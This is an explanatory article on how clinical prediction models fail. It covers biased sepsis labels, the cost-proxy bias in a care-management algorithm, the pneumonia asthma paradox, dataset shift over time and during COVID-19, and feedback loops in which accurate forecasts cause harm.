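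Blood cultures matter more for sepsis labels. After matching, 10.3% of White patients in Boston had a blood culture, compared with 9.5% of Black patients, and the gap in Ann Arbor was 0.7 percentage points. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage, so doctors didn't order every test less often for them. The study can't show whether either group had too few tests. But if the relative gap in Boston were the same among patients with sepsis, Black patients' labels would understate sepsis by about 8% relative to White patients' labels.

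Fairness audits that use the same labels can't detect this kind of error. Wong and colleagues found no sign that version 2 did disproportionately worse for any race, and at Mass General Brigham its AUROC was higher for Black patients (0.92) than for White patients (0.88). Both audits used Sepsis-3, so septic patients without a culture counted as healthy whatever their race.

### What better labels cost

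Statistical correction is probably the cheapest remedy. A developer could train only on tested patients, but this may discard much of the data and produce a model that doesn't work for anyone else. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a method that keeps everyone:

1. Fit a model of the illness to the tested patients.
2. Fit another model that estimates how likely doctors were to test each patient, given the patient's measurements and group.
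3. Replace each untested patient's negative label with the illness model's estimate of their risk.
4. Refit the illness model to all patients, pushing down the estimates for untested patients whom doctors would usually have tested.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The method reduced the gap between groups without lowering the overall AUROC, on simulated data and on a sepsis task that combined clinical records with simulated testing decisions. Simulation was necessary because ordinary records don't show whether untested patients were ill. The method assumes that, among patients with the same measurements, group membership affects who is tested but not who is ill. It also provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

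Physicians can instead review the records and decide who had sepsis. *Sepsis in silico* describes a project in which an 18-member committee labelled 375 emergency visits. Two experts read each record, and a third joined them if needed. Reviewers can recognise sepsis that nobody treated if the chart contains enough evidence. But if each review took 15 minutes, reviewing Mass General Brigham's roughly 250,000 training encounters twice would take 125,000 hours, or about 60 years of full-time work for one person.

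Reviewers also depend on what the treating doctors chose to measure and write down. In *Sequential Application of Time-Stratified Demographic, Vital, Clinical–Laboratory, and Microbiology Variables* (2026), panels of three physicians who had not treated the patients made the diagnosis without seeing the results of two of the blood tests under study. The panels still saw vital signs and other laboratory results that the study was also evaluating. Those measurements may look more accurate than they are because the panels used them to make the diagnosis.

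Some hospitals can confirm sepsis while the patient is still admitted. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), a specialist sepsis unit reviewed cases within hours and recorded when it confirmed them. This avoids relying on billing codes written after discharge, but it requires a standing team of specialists. The unit reviewed only patients flagged by one of six detection routes, so it could miss cases that none of them flagged.

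A hospital that can't check every label should probably start with those in its test data. *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (2025) compared hospital records of gestational diabetes with validated diagnoses and found that the records missed 14% of cases. Correcting the training labels hardly changed the model's performance, but correcting the test labels noticeably changed its measured precision. Sepsis may be different, because labels are probably missing more often for patients whose illness is hard to recognise.

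Even a reviewed test set has to be large. If 2.9% of patients have sepsis, a random sample of 375 patients would include about 11 with sepsis, and the held-out guarantee would leave a margin of error of 41 percentage points on the alert's sensitivity. Reviewing only patients who had cultures would find more cases per hour of work, but it would exclude the untreated patients the review was meant to find.

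## What happens when the model predicts a stand-in for what matters?

A label can be correct for every patient and still measure the wrong thing. Hospital records don't measure how much help a patient needs, so a developer who wants to find the neediest patients may train a model to predict next year's medical spending instead. Spending is then a proxy target, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of the one the developer cares about. An insurer's record of what it paid is usually accurate, unlike a sepsis label, which can be wrong about who had sepsis.

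### A perfect forecast that picks the wrong patients

In an invented example, a patient in group A and a patient in group B each have 10 units of medical need, but patients in group B receive less care for the same need. Their hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $9,000.

| | Patient in group A | Patient in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need | 10 units | 10 units |
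| Spending per unit of need | $1,000 | $800 |
| Predicted spending | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Actual spending | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Offered extra help? | Yes | No |
| Need required to qualify | 9 units | 11.25 units |

The model predicts both patients' spending to the dollar, yet people in group B must be 25% sicker than people in group A to get the same help. More data or a better algorithm wouldn't change this, because the predictions are already exact.

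### The care management algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found much the same pattern in a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

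The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

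The spending forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were, on average, sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26.3% more active chronic conditions (4.8 versus 3.8). Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

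The two findings are compatible because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons why insured patients might still get less care, such as poor transport, work or childcare duties, doctors' biases and distrust of the health system. The study doesn't show how much each contributes.

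Comparing only average costs and scores would have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and slightly higher average scores. But they were also considerably sicker, averaging 1.90 active chronic conditions against 1.20, and their higher scores didn't fully reflect this.

To estimate how many patients the gap affected, the researchers simulated its removal. They swapped a White patient just above the 97th percentile with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

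The paper's abstract describes this as a rise in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", but the figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, the share of Black patients selected automatically in a given year would rise from about 4.5% to 12%. The simulation also relies on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no real model would know in advance, and it never brings in a sicker White patient from below the threshold. It is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a repaired algorithm would do.

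### What a different label changed

The researchers then trained three models of their own, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% on held-out data.

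| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome it had trained on, but was also of some use for finding the others. The racial make-up of the group varied far more than predictive performance did, and the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who compared only predictive performance might have considered the choice of label a minor detail.

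Predicting costs was still a reasonable idea. The programmes aim partly to save money, and Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that spending sums up a patient's needs efficiently and is available in many datasets without cleaning. Predicting costs was also standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not have exposed the problem.

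The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues described the next step as an unpaid collaboration to build improvements into a future version, so the 84% comes from an experiment and doesn't show what happened to patients.

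### How the maker and regulators responded

The study didn't name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called their conclusions misleading. Optum said the cost model was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

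Optum was right that its forecasts were accurate, but the hospital's data give less support to its appeal to doctors' judgement. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. So doctors and the rest of the enrolment process corrected very little of the bias, although administrative rules also affected who could join.

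New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019. They told the company to show that the algorithm wasn't racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth defended the product by saying that predicting cost was "what it was designed to do".

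Later rules for insurers were broader, but they don't fit this case very well. Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance*, note that the national association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin in 2023 on how states can use their existing powers over insurers' AI systems. In July 2024, New York told insurers to check that their AI systems don't unfairly discriminate between people in similar situations, and to look for a less biased alternative if a system has a disproportionate effect on one group. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that the state will hold insurers responsible for biased underwriting or pricing even if it comes from an outside tool. Underwriting and pricing don't include a hospital's choice of patients for extra nursing. Impact Pro might also have passed a pricing test, because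 insurers need to predict cost to set a price, and the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups.

Some companies and researchers took up the idea of checking a second outcome. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested its MARA risk models for racial bias with metrics similar to those of Obermeyer and colleagues. MARA doesn't use prior cost as an input, partly to avoid giving high scores to patients who receive too much care. Removing cost from the inputs isn't enough, though, because a developer can still train a model to predict future cost from diagnoses and drugs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats illness and cost as separate outcomes in its example of a care management programme. It counts an error when the algorithm enrols a healthy person or leaves out a very sick one.

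### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

Even a model that predicts the outcome doctors care about, such as death, can be dangerous to follow. In the 1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its data covered 14,199 patients admitted to 78 American hospitals, where about 11% of them died.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained a program that learned if-then rules from 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. They knew plain accuracy was a poor guide. The most accurate set of rules was right 89.9% of the time, but it classed almost everyone as low-risk, including 422 patients who died. Clinicians wanted at least 99% of "low-risk" patients to survive. The researchers met this standard by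 raising the penalty for classing a patient as low-risk who then died. The resulting rules classed 1,521 patients as low-risk, of whom 15 died, although their overall accuracy was only 44.6%.

In one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so they would not want to send these patients home. But the pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

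In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. The doctors on the project offered these explanations after seeing the rule. The explanations are plausible, but the records were not a direct test of them.

The project's neural network was more accurate than the rules. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected that, but nobody could tell what other patterns it had learned. They judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression, where a person could find and change the weight for asthma.

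Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate model that people could still read. It adds up a separate curve for each input:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve a doctor can inspect, such as risk plotted against age. The model reached an AUROC of 0.857 on the held-out patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these two patterns as well. The rule learner hadn't revealed them in the 1990s, so fixing the asthma rule alone would have left them in place.

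### Risk under usual care is different from benefit

The pneumonia models estimated how likely patients were to die under the care that hospitals usually gave them. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know how much admission would change that risk:

benefit of admission = (risk of death if sent home) − (risk of death if admitted)

In an invented example, suppose that every patient in the training data was admitted, as in the Pittsburgh data.

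| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death if admitted | 5% | 10% |
| Risk of death if sent home | 25% | 12% |
| Benefit of admission | 20 points | 2 points |

A model that predicted the recorded deaths perfectly would give patients with asthma a risk of 5% and the others 10%. If the hospital had to send one group home based on these risks, it would send home the patients with asthma, even though they gain ten times as much from admission.

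The model would be safe to use in this way if patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital also had a very low risk at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) state this assumption in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*. They adopted it because they had no data on patients treated at home. The asthma rule shows how the assumption can fail.

Whether a model like this is correct depends on its use. Caruana points out that it would suit an insurer setting aside money for future care, because the insurer wants to know how many patients will survive under usual treatment. It would be wrong for deciding whom to admit. (Predictions can also change the care patients receive and so bring about their own outcomes, which is a separate problem.)

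Need and benefit can differ too. A patient may be very ill and gain little from a nurse's phone calls, while a less ill patient avoids a hospital stay because of them. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Finding the patients who would gain most from care management requires estimating its effect on each person, but health systems assume that the neediest will benefit most. A model trained to predict chronic conditions may therefore still be predicting a stand-in for benefit, though probably a better one than total spending. Avoidable costs might be better still, because care management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

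### Why held-out accuracy can't reveal either fault

Held-out patients come from the same records as the training patients and have the same kind of label. In the spending example, the test compares predicted dollars with actual dollars and finds no error. The test data contain no measure of need, so the test would give the same result if group B's unmet need were twice as large.

In the pneumonia example, the held-out patients with asthma also received intensive treatment, and only 5% of them died. The model's prediction of 5% therefore looks perfect. If a doctor corrected the prediction to 25%, which is these patients' risk of dying if sent home, it would appear five times too high on the test.

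Fixing either fault can therefore lower the measured accuracy. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will tend to pick the one that has learned the asthma pattern. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that learning this pattern gives such models high test accuracy. The model trained on chronic conditions selected more of the sickest patients than the cost model did, but it scored worse when judged on costs. A larger test set would not fix this problem, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how well the model predicts the stand-in.

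### Checks that can find these faults

Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in the care management algorithm by auditing the model against a second outcome. In the invented example, an auditor who compared people with predicted spending of $9,000 would find 9 units of need in group A and 11.25 in group B. Obermeyer has urged developers to run this kind of check before a product reaches patients.

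The audit requires information that outsiders rarely have. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the patients' later health records. They also needed each patient's race, which the algorithm didn't use. An audit by race won't reveal other gaps, such as one between rural and urban patients.

The second outcome can also have the same bias as the first. A chronic condition appears in the record only if someone diagnoses it. If doctors failed to record 10% of group B's need, the audit would count about 10.1 units instead of 11.25, and the gap would appear to be 12.5% rather than 25%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients who receive care.

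A broader outcome can also help with the asthma problem. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a later database of 2,287 patients that included people treated at home. Bad outcomes included death within 30 days, severe complications, and admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. A patient whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would no longer look low-risk. But this label depends partly on doctors' decisions about whom to send to intensive care, so it has some of the weaknesses of sepsis labels.

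Inspecting a model works best when the model has learned something an expert will recognise as odd. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. A misleading pattern in a less familiar variable could easily go unnoticed. Large models are also hard to read in full. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, but a model of hospital readmission in the same paper had more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the largest terms for three patients.

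An expert who finds a bad pattern still has to decide what should replace it. The expert can set the effect of asthma to zero or make it positive, but data on hospital patients can't show how dangerous it would be to send those patients home. Caruana recommends keeping the asthma variable in training and editing the model afterwards, rather than deleting the variable first, because a model trained without it could pick up part of its effect from related facts such as wheezing.

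Inspecthe model would probably have done little to expose the spending problem, because race wasn't an input and every term could look like a sensible predictor of cost. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) attributes the bias to social conditions that lead to lower spending on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses. An inspector would have to know about those conditions, and ask what the model was trained to predict, before an accurate cost forecast looked suspicious.

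Estimating treatment effects comes closest to answering the doctor's question but is also the most demanding approach. The ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned pneumonia patients to hospital or home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues considered this unethical, because it would send some severely ill people home. A trial would also need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in deaths from 12% to 10%. Care management seems better suited to a trial, since places are scarce and a hospital could allocate some of them by lottery among similar patients.

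Researchers can try to estimate treatment effects from ordinary records if similar patients received different treatments. The original pneumonia data couldn't show the effect of home treatment because every patient was in hospital. Doctors also tend to send home the patients who look well, so even in records that include both settings, home treatment will appear safer than it is unless the records capture everything the doctors noticed.

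Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues suggested a more practical trial that would randomly give some clinicians access to the model and not others. If the clinicians with access sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well, that would be good evidence for the tool as a whole. The trial could still miss harm to a small group, such as patients with asthma, if the average result was good.

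## What happens when patients, hospitals or habits change after training?

The pneumonia and spending models were already faulty when their training ended, but other models start out sound and go wrong later. The held-out guarantee covers only patients from the same population as the test cases. Hospitals keep changing that population by admitting different patients, buying equipment and revising their routines, and sometimes the tool itself causes the change.

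### Three forms of deployment shift

A model may be used on patients who differ from those it was trained on. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, used records from the Veterans Health Administration to train a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Most American veterans are men, so a general hospital has good reason to check the model before relying on it. The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* reports that a team studied the model using the records of more than 700,000 people and thought highly of it, but found that it needed some adjustment.

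The way a hospital records data and the equipment it uses can change even when its patients don't. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a guide for clinicians, lists new coding practices and laboratory equipment among the reasons models get worse. Models that read images have a similar weakness, because an image can carry traces of the machine that made it. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department, and that 300 of 1,000 portable images show pneumonia, compared with 50 of 1,000 from the department. A model that based its predictions only on the machine would reach an AUROC of 0.72 on held-out images from that hospital, but 0.5, no better than chance, at a hospital that used one machine for everyone.

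The relation between findings and outcome can also change. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2023) gives the example of a sepsis model that learns to associate lactate orders with a high risk, because doctors tend to order the test when they are worried. If a new policy makes the test more routine, doctors will also order it for many patients they aren't worried about. An order will then be a much weaker sign of high risk, even though the patients are the same and the records are accurate.

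These forms often occur together, but telling them apart helps because they need different repairs. A hospital may be able to translate new diagnosis codes back into the old ones without retraining the model. If a finding has changed its meaning, the model has to be retrained, which requires collecting labelled data from new patients.

### When sepsis becomes rarer

A shift can halve the value of an alert even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay exactly the same. The positive predictive value depends on those two figures and on p, the share of patients who have the condition:

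positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Version 2 of the Epic alert had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at Michigan, where 4.1% of patients had sepsis. Here is what would happen if that share fell to 2%:

| Per 1,000 patients | 4.1% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 20 |
| True alarms | 25 | 12 |
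| False alarms | 163 | 167 |
| All flagged patients | 188 | 179 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 7% |

Staff would see about fourteen false alarms for each true one, up from about seven. They might not notice for some time, because the total number of flagged patients would hardly change.

Predicted risks would also become too high. If septic and non-septic patients each look the same as before, the correct odds for each patient are the old odds multiplied by (0.02/0.98) / (0.041/0.959), or about 0.48. A patient whose score used to mean a 20% risk would now have a risk of about 11%. This is one of the easier shifts to correct, because a hospital that knows the new rate can multiply every patient's predicted odds by the same number.

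Real hospitals rarely change in only one respect, though. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of patients had sepsis, yet 20% of the patients that version 2 flagged had it, because its specificity there was 96%, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

### One model at nine hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, investigated why Epic's original sepsis model works better at some hospitals than others. They compared its performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

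The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, which is plausible. On a ward where almost everyone has a fever and abnormal blood tests, septic patients differ less from the rest, so the AUROC will be lower even if the model's predictions for individual patients are no less accurate.

Nine hospitals are too few to show which factor matters most, however many patients each one treats. Hospitals with more cancer patients probably also have more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses, so it is hard to separate the effects of these three factors by comparing only nine hospitals.

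Lyons and colleagues concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may also be rarer. But as the arithmetic above shows, rarer sepsis also means more false alarms. To keep 13% of flags correct when sepsis falls from 4.1% to 2%, specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 92%. The MetroHealth result shows that a gain of that size is possible, but a hospital would need to measure it.

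*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found such differences even within one institution. It tested which clinical variables were associated with sepsis in each of nine services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables had a statistically significant association, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may come from sample size, since weak associations are harder to detect among fewer patients. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent association in all nine services. Simple scores with fixed rules lost accuracy where their variables were less informative. Machine-learning models lost less, so a supervised model isn't necessarily more fragile than a simple score.

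### The first weeks of the pandemic

COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic model at hospitals in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis. They used an alert threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% over the same period, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. By the fifth week there were 1,504 alerts a day. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many.

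Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but this can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the roughly 3,500 missing patients would have set off an alert, the rest would still have produced 953 alerts a day, or 14% of the smaller number of patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from the model's response to a disease absent from its training data.

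The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show how many of the extra alerts were wrong. Many may have correctly flagged patients in danger, since more than a quarter of people hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so a correct alert could still prompt the wrong treatment. Staff also had less time to respond. Karandeep Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that hospitals can handle only so many alerts, even with plenty of resources.

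### How a model ages over a decade

Slower changes can do as much damage. In 2022 STAT and researchers at MIT tested how a sepsis model would have performed if a hospital had trained it and then left it unchanged for ten years. The experiment, which Yang, Karstens and colleagues describe in the technical paper *AI Gone Astray*, used the records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The commercial models weren't public, so the team built replicas from the types of input that Epic and another company, Dascena, were known to use. Epic's list had more than 40 inputs, including diagnoses and medication orders, while Dascena's had only age and six vital signs.

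For each list, the team fitted a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements hour by hour. They trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010, then tested them on other patients from those years and on patients from each later period. The table shows the AUROC in the earliest and latest periods. It also shows the result of a more common test, in which the team trained and tested models on patients drawn at random from all years.

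| Replica | Random mix of years | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's inputs, neural network | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.525 |
| Epic's inputs, logistic regression | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.626 |
| Dascena's inputs, neural network | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Dascena's inputs, logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.640 |

The model that scored best in the usual test deteriorated the most over time, and by the last period it was barely better than guessing. The usual test splits records from all years at random, so the training and test sets contain the same mix of old and new records. It therefore can't measure how well a model will perform on future records.

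The main suspected cause was the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. Models trained only on the old codes couldn't use the new ones. When the researchers removed the diagnosis codes and retrained, the neural network's AUROC fell by 0.045 over the decade instead of 0.204. Leaving the codes out barely lowered the AUROC in the usual test, from 0.787 to 0.783.

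Yang and colleagues call the code change a major cause of the decline, and for the neural network it clearly was. It doesn't explain the logistic regression's decline, because that model lost about 0.08 with or without the codes.

A change in testing also affected the labels. Over the decade, staff took fewer microbiology samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours to 12. The Sepsis-3 definition dates an infection partly from those samples, so patients could seem to develop sepsis later even if they fell ill no later than before. Clinicians told the team that the hospital's recent acquisitions and partnerships might have changed which patients it treated and how its staff worked.

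The replicas' results don't measure how the performance of Epic's or Dascena's own products changed over time, and a real hospital might have retrained its model during those years. The experiment is better evidence about the testing method than about those products. A developer who wants to know how a model's performance will change should train it on earlier years and test it on later ones.

### When a successful alert spoils its own data

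Some shifts happen because the tool works. Suppose 100 patients have the same warning signs, and 40 of them will die without extra care. A model learns this risk correctly, and the hospital sends an alert for anyone above 30%. Doctors respond to every alert, and only 20 patients die. The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The new model estimates the risk at 20%, so doctors get no alerts for the next 100 patients with these signs, and 40 of them die.

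As in the asthma example, treatment makes dangerous signs look safe, but here the model's own alerts led to the treatment. The invented numbers are for a hospital where doctors always follow the alerts. If doctors ignored the alerts, the new records would still be good training data. The records become more misleading as the alerts lead to more effective treatment.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, the specificity of a model that predicted death fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining.

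One model can also distort the data used to train another. The death model lost 8% to 15% of specificity when trained on records from after the introduction of a kidney-injury model, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. Running both models at once reduced the effective accuracy of each by 1% to 28%, because once doctors act on one prediction, the other is out of date.

These losses are simulated, and their ranges are wide because they depend heavily on how doctors respond, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The team found no updating method that worked in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients the predictions have affected. That would at least let developers separate these patients from the rest. But if every patient with certain signs triggers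 an alert and gets treatment, there is no record of what happens to such patients without treatment.

### How a gloomy forecast can confirm itself

In the example above, the doctors treated the patients at highest risk, but doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good outlook. A forecast of a poor outcome can then bring about that outcome, because the patient doesn't get the treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) work out when this happens and whether accuracy checks would catch it.

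The paper's main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it was helping.

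With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive after six months if only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, and the model's AUROC goes up. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, with a tie counting as half. Here, the model ranks a pair correctly if the patient who died had a fast-growing tumour and the survivor had a slow-growing one.

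- Before the policy: 0.60 × 0.60 + ½ × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60) = 0.60
- After the policy: 0.75 × 0.67 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67) ≈ 0.71

Withdrawing treatment has widened the gap between the two groups and made them easier to tell apart, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would think its model had improved.

A calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% now do. The obvious fix is to refit the model to the new records so that it predicts 20%. Its forecasts are then correct, its AUROC is higher than before, and the hospital has even more reason to withhold radiotherapy from these patients.

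van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. So a hospital that insists on stable calibration is asking for a tool with no effect. Poorer calibration isn't a good sign in itself either, since both helpful and harmful tools can cause it.

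A change in AUROC is equally ambiguous without some knowledge of how the hospital treated patients before. The paper works through the possible cases:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a bad forecast | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
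| Patients with a bad forecast | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The bottom row covers an alert that prompts treatment for high-risk patients who would otherwise have had none. If the treatment works, fewer of them have the bad outcome. Their outcomes then look more like those of low-risk patients, so the AUROC falls, and a hospital might withdraw a tool that was saving lives.

The table holds only when the model uses one yes-or-no fact, the old policy treated everyone alike and the mix of patients stays the same. Real treatment decisions are more complicated, so the paper doesn't recommend the table for evaluating new models. But under those simple conditions, its numerical experiments produced harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

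A similar problem could arise with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, which excludes some patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then get worse because they no longer receive the treatment. If the machines improved enough to save such patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because it would no longer be using ECMO to treat them.

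Both examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often this happens. But doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This policy may well be right, but the score's accuracy can't show whether it is.

### Retraining on local patients

Fitting a model to a hospital's own records is a sensible way to handle differences between hospitals. Retraining and recalibrating a tool that predicts readmission or death within a week of leaving intensive care significantly improved its predictions, according to a study reported in HealthITAnalytics' *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model*. Epic's version 2 also uses local training, but its accuracy still varied between the hospitals that trained it locally.

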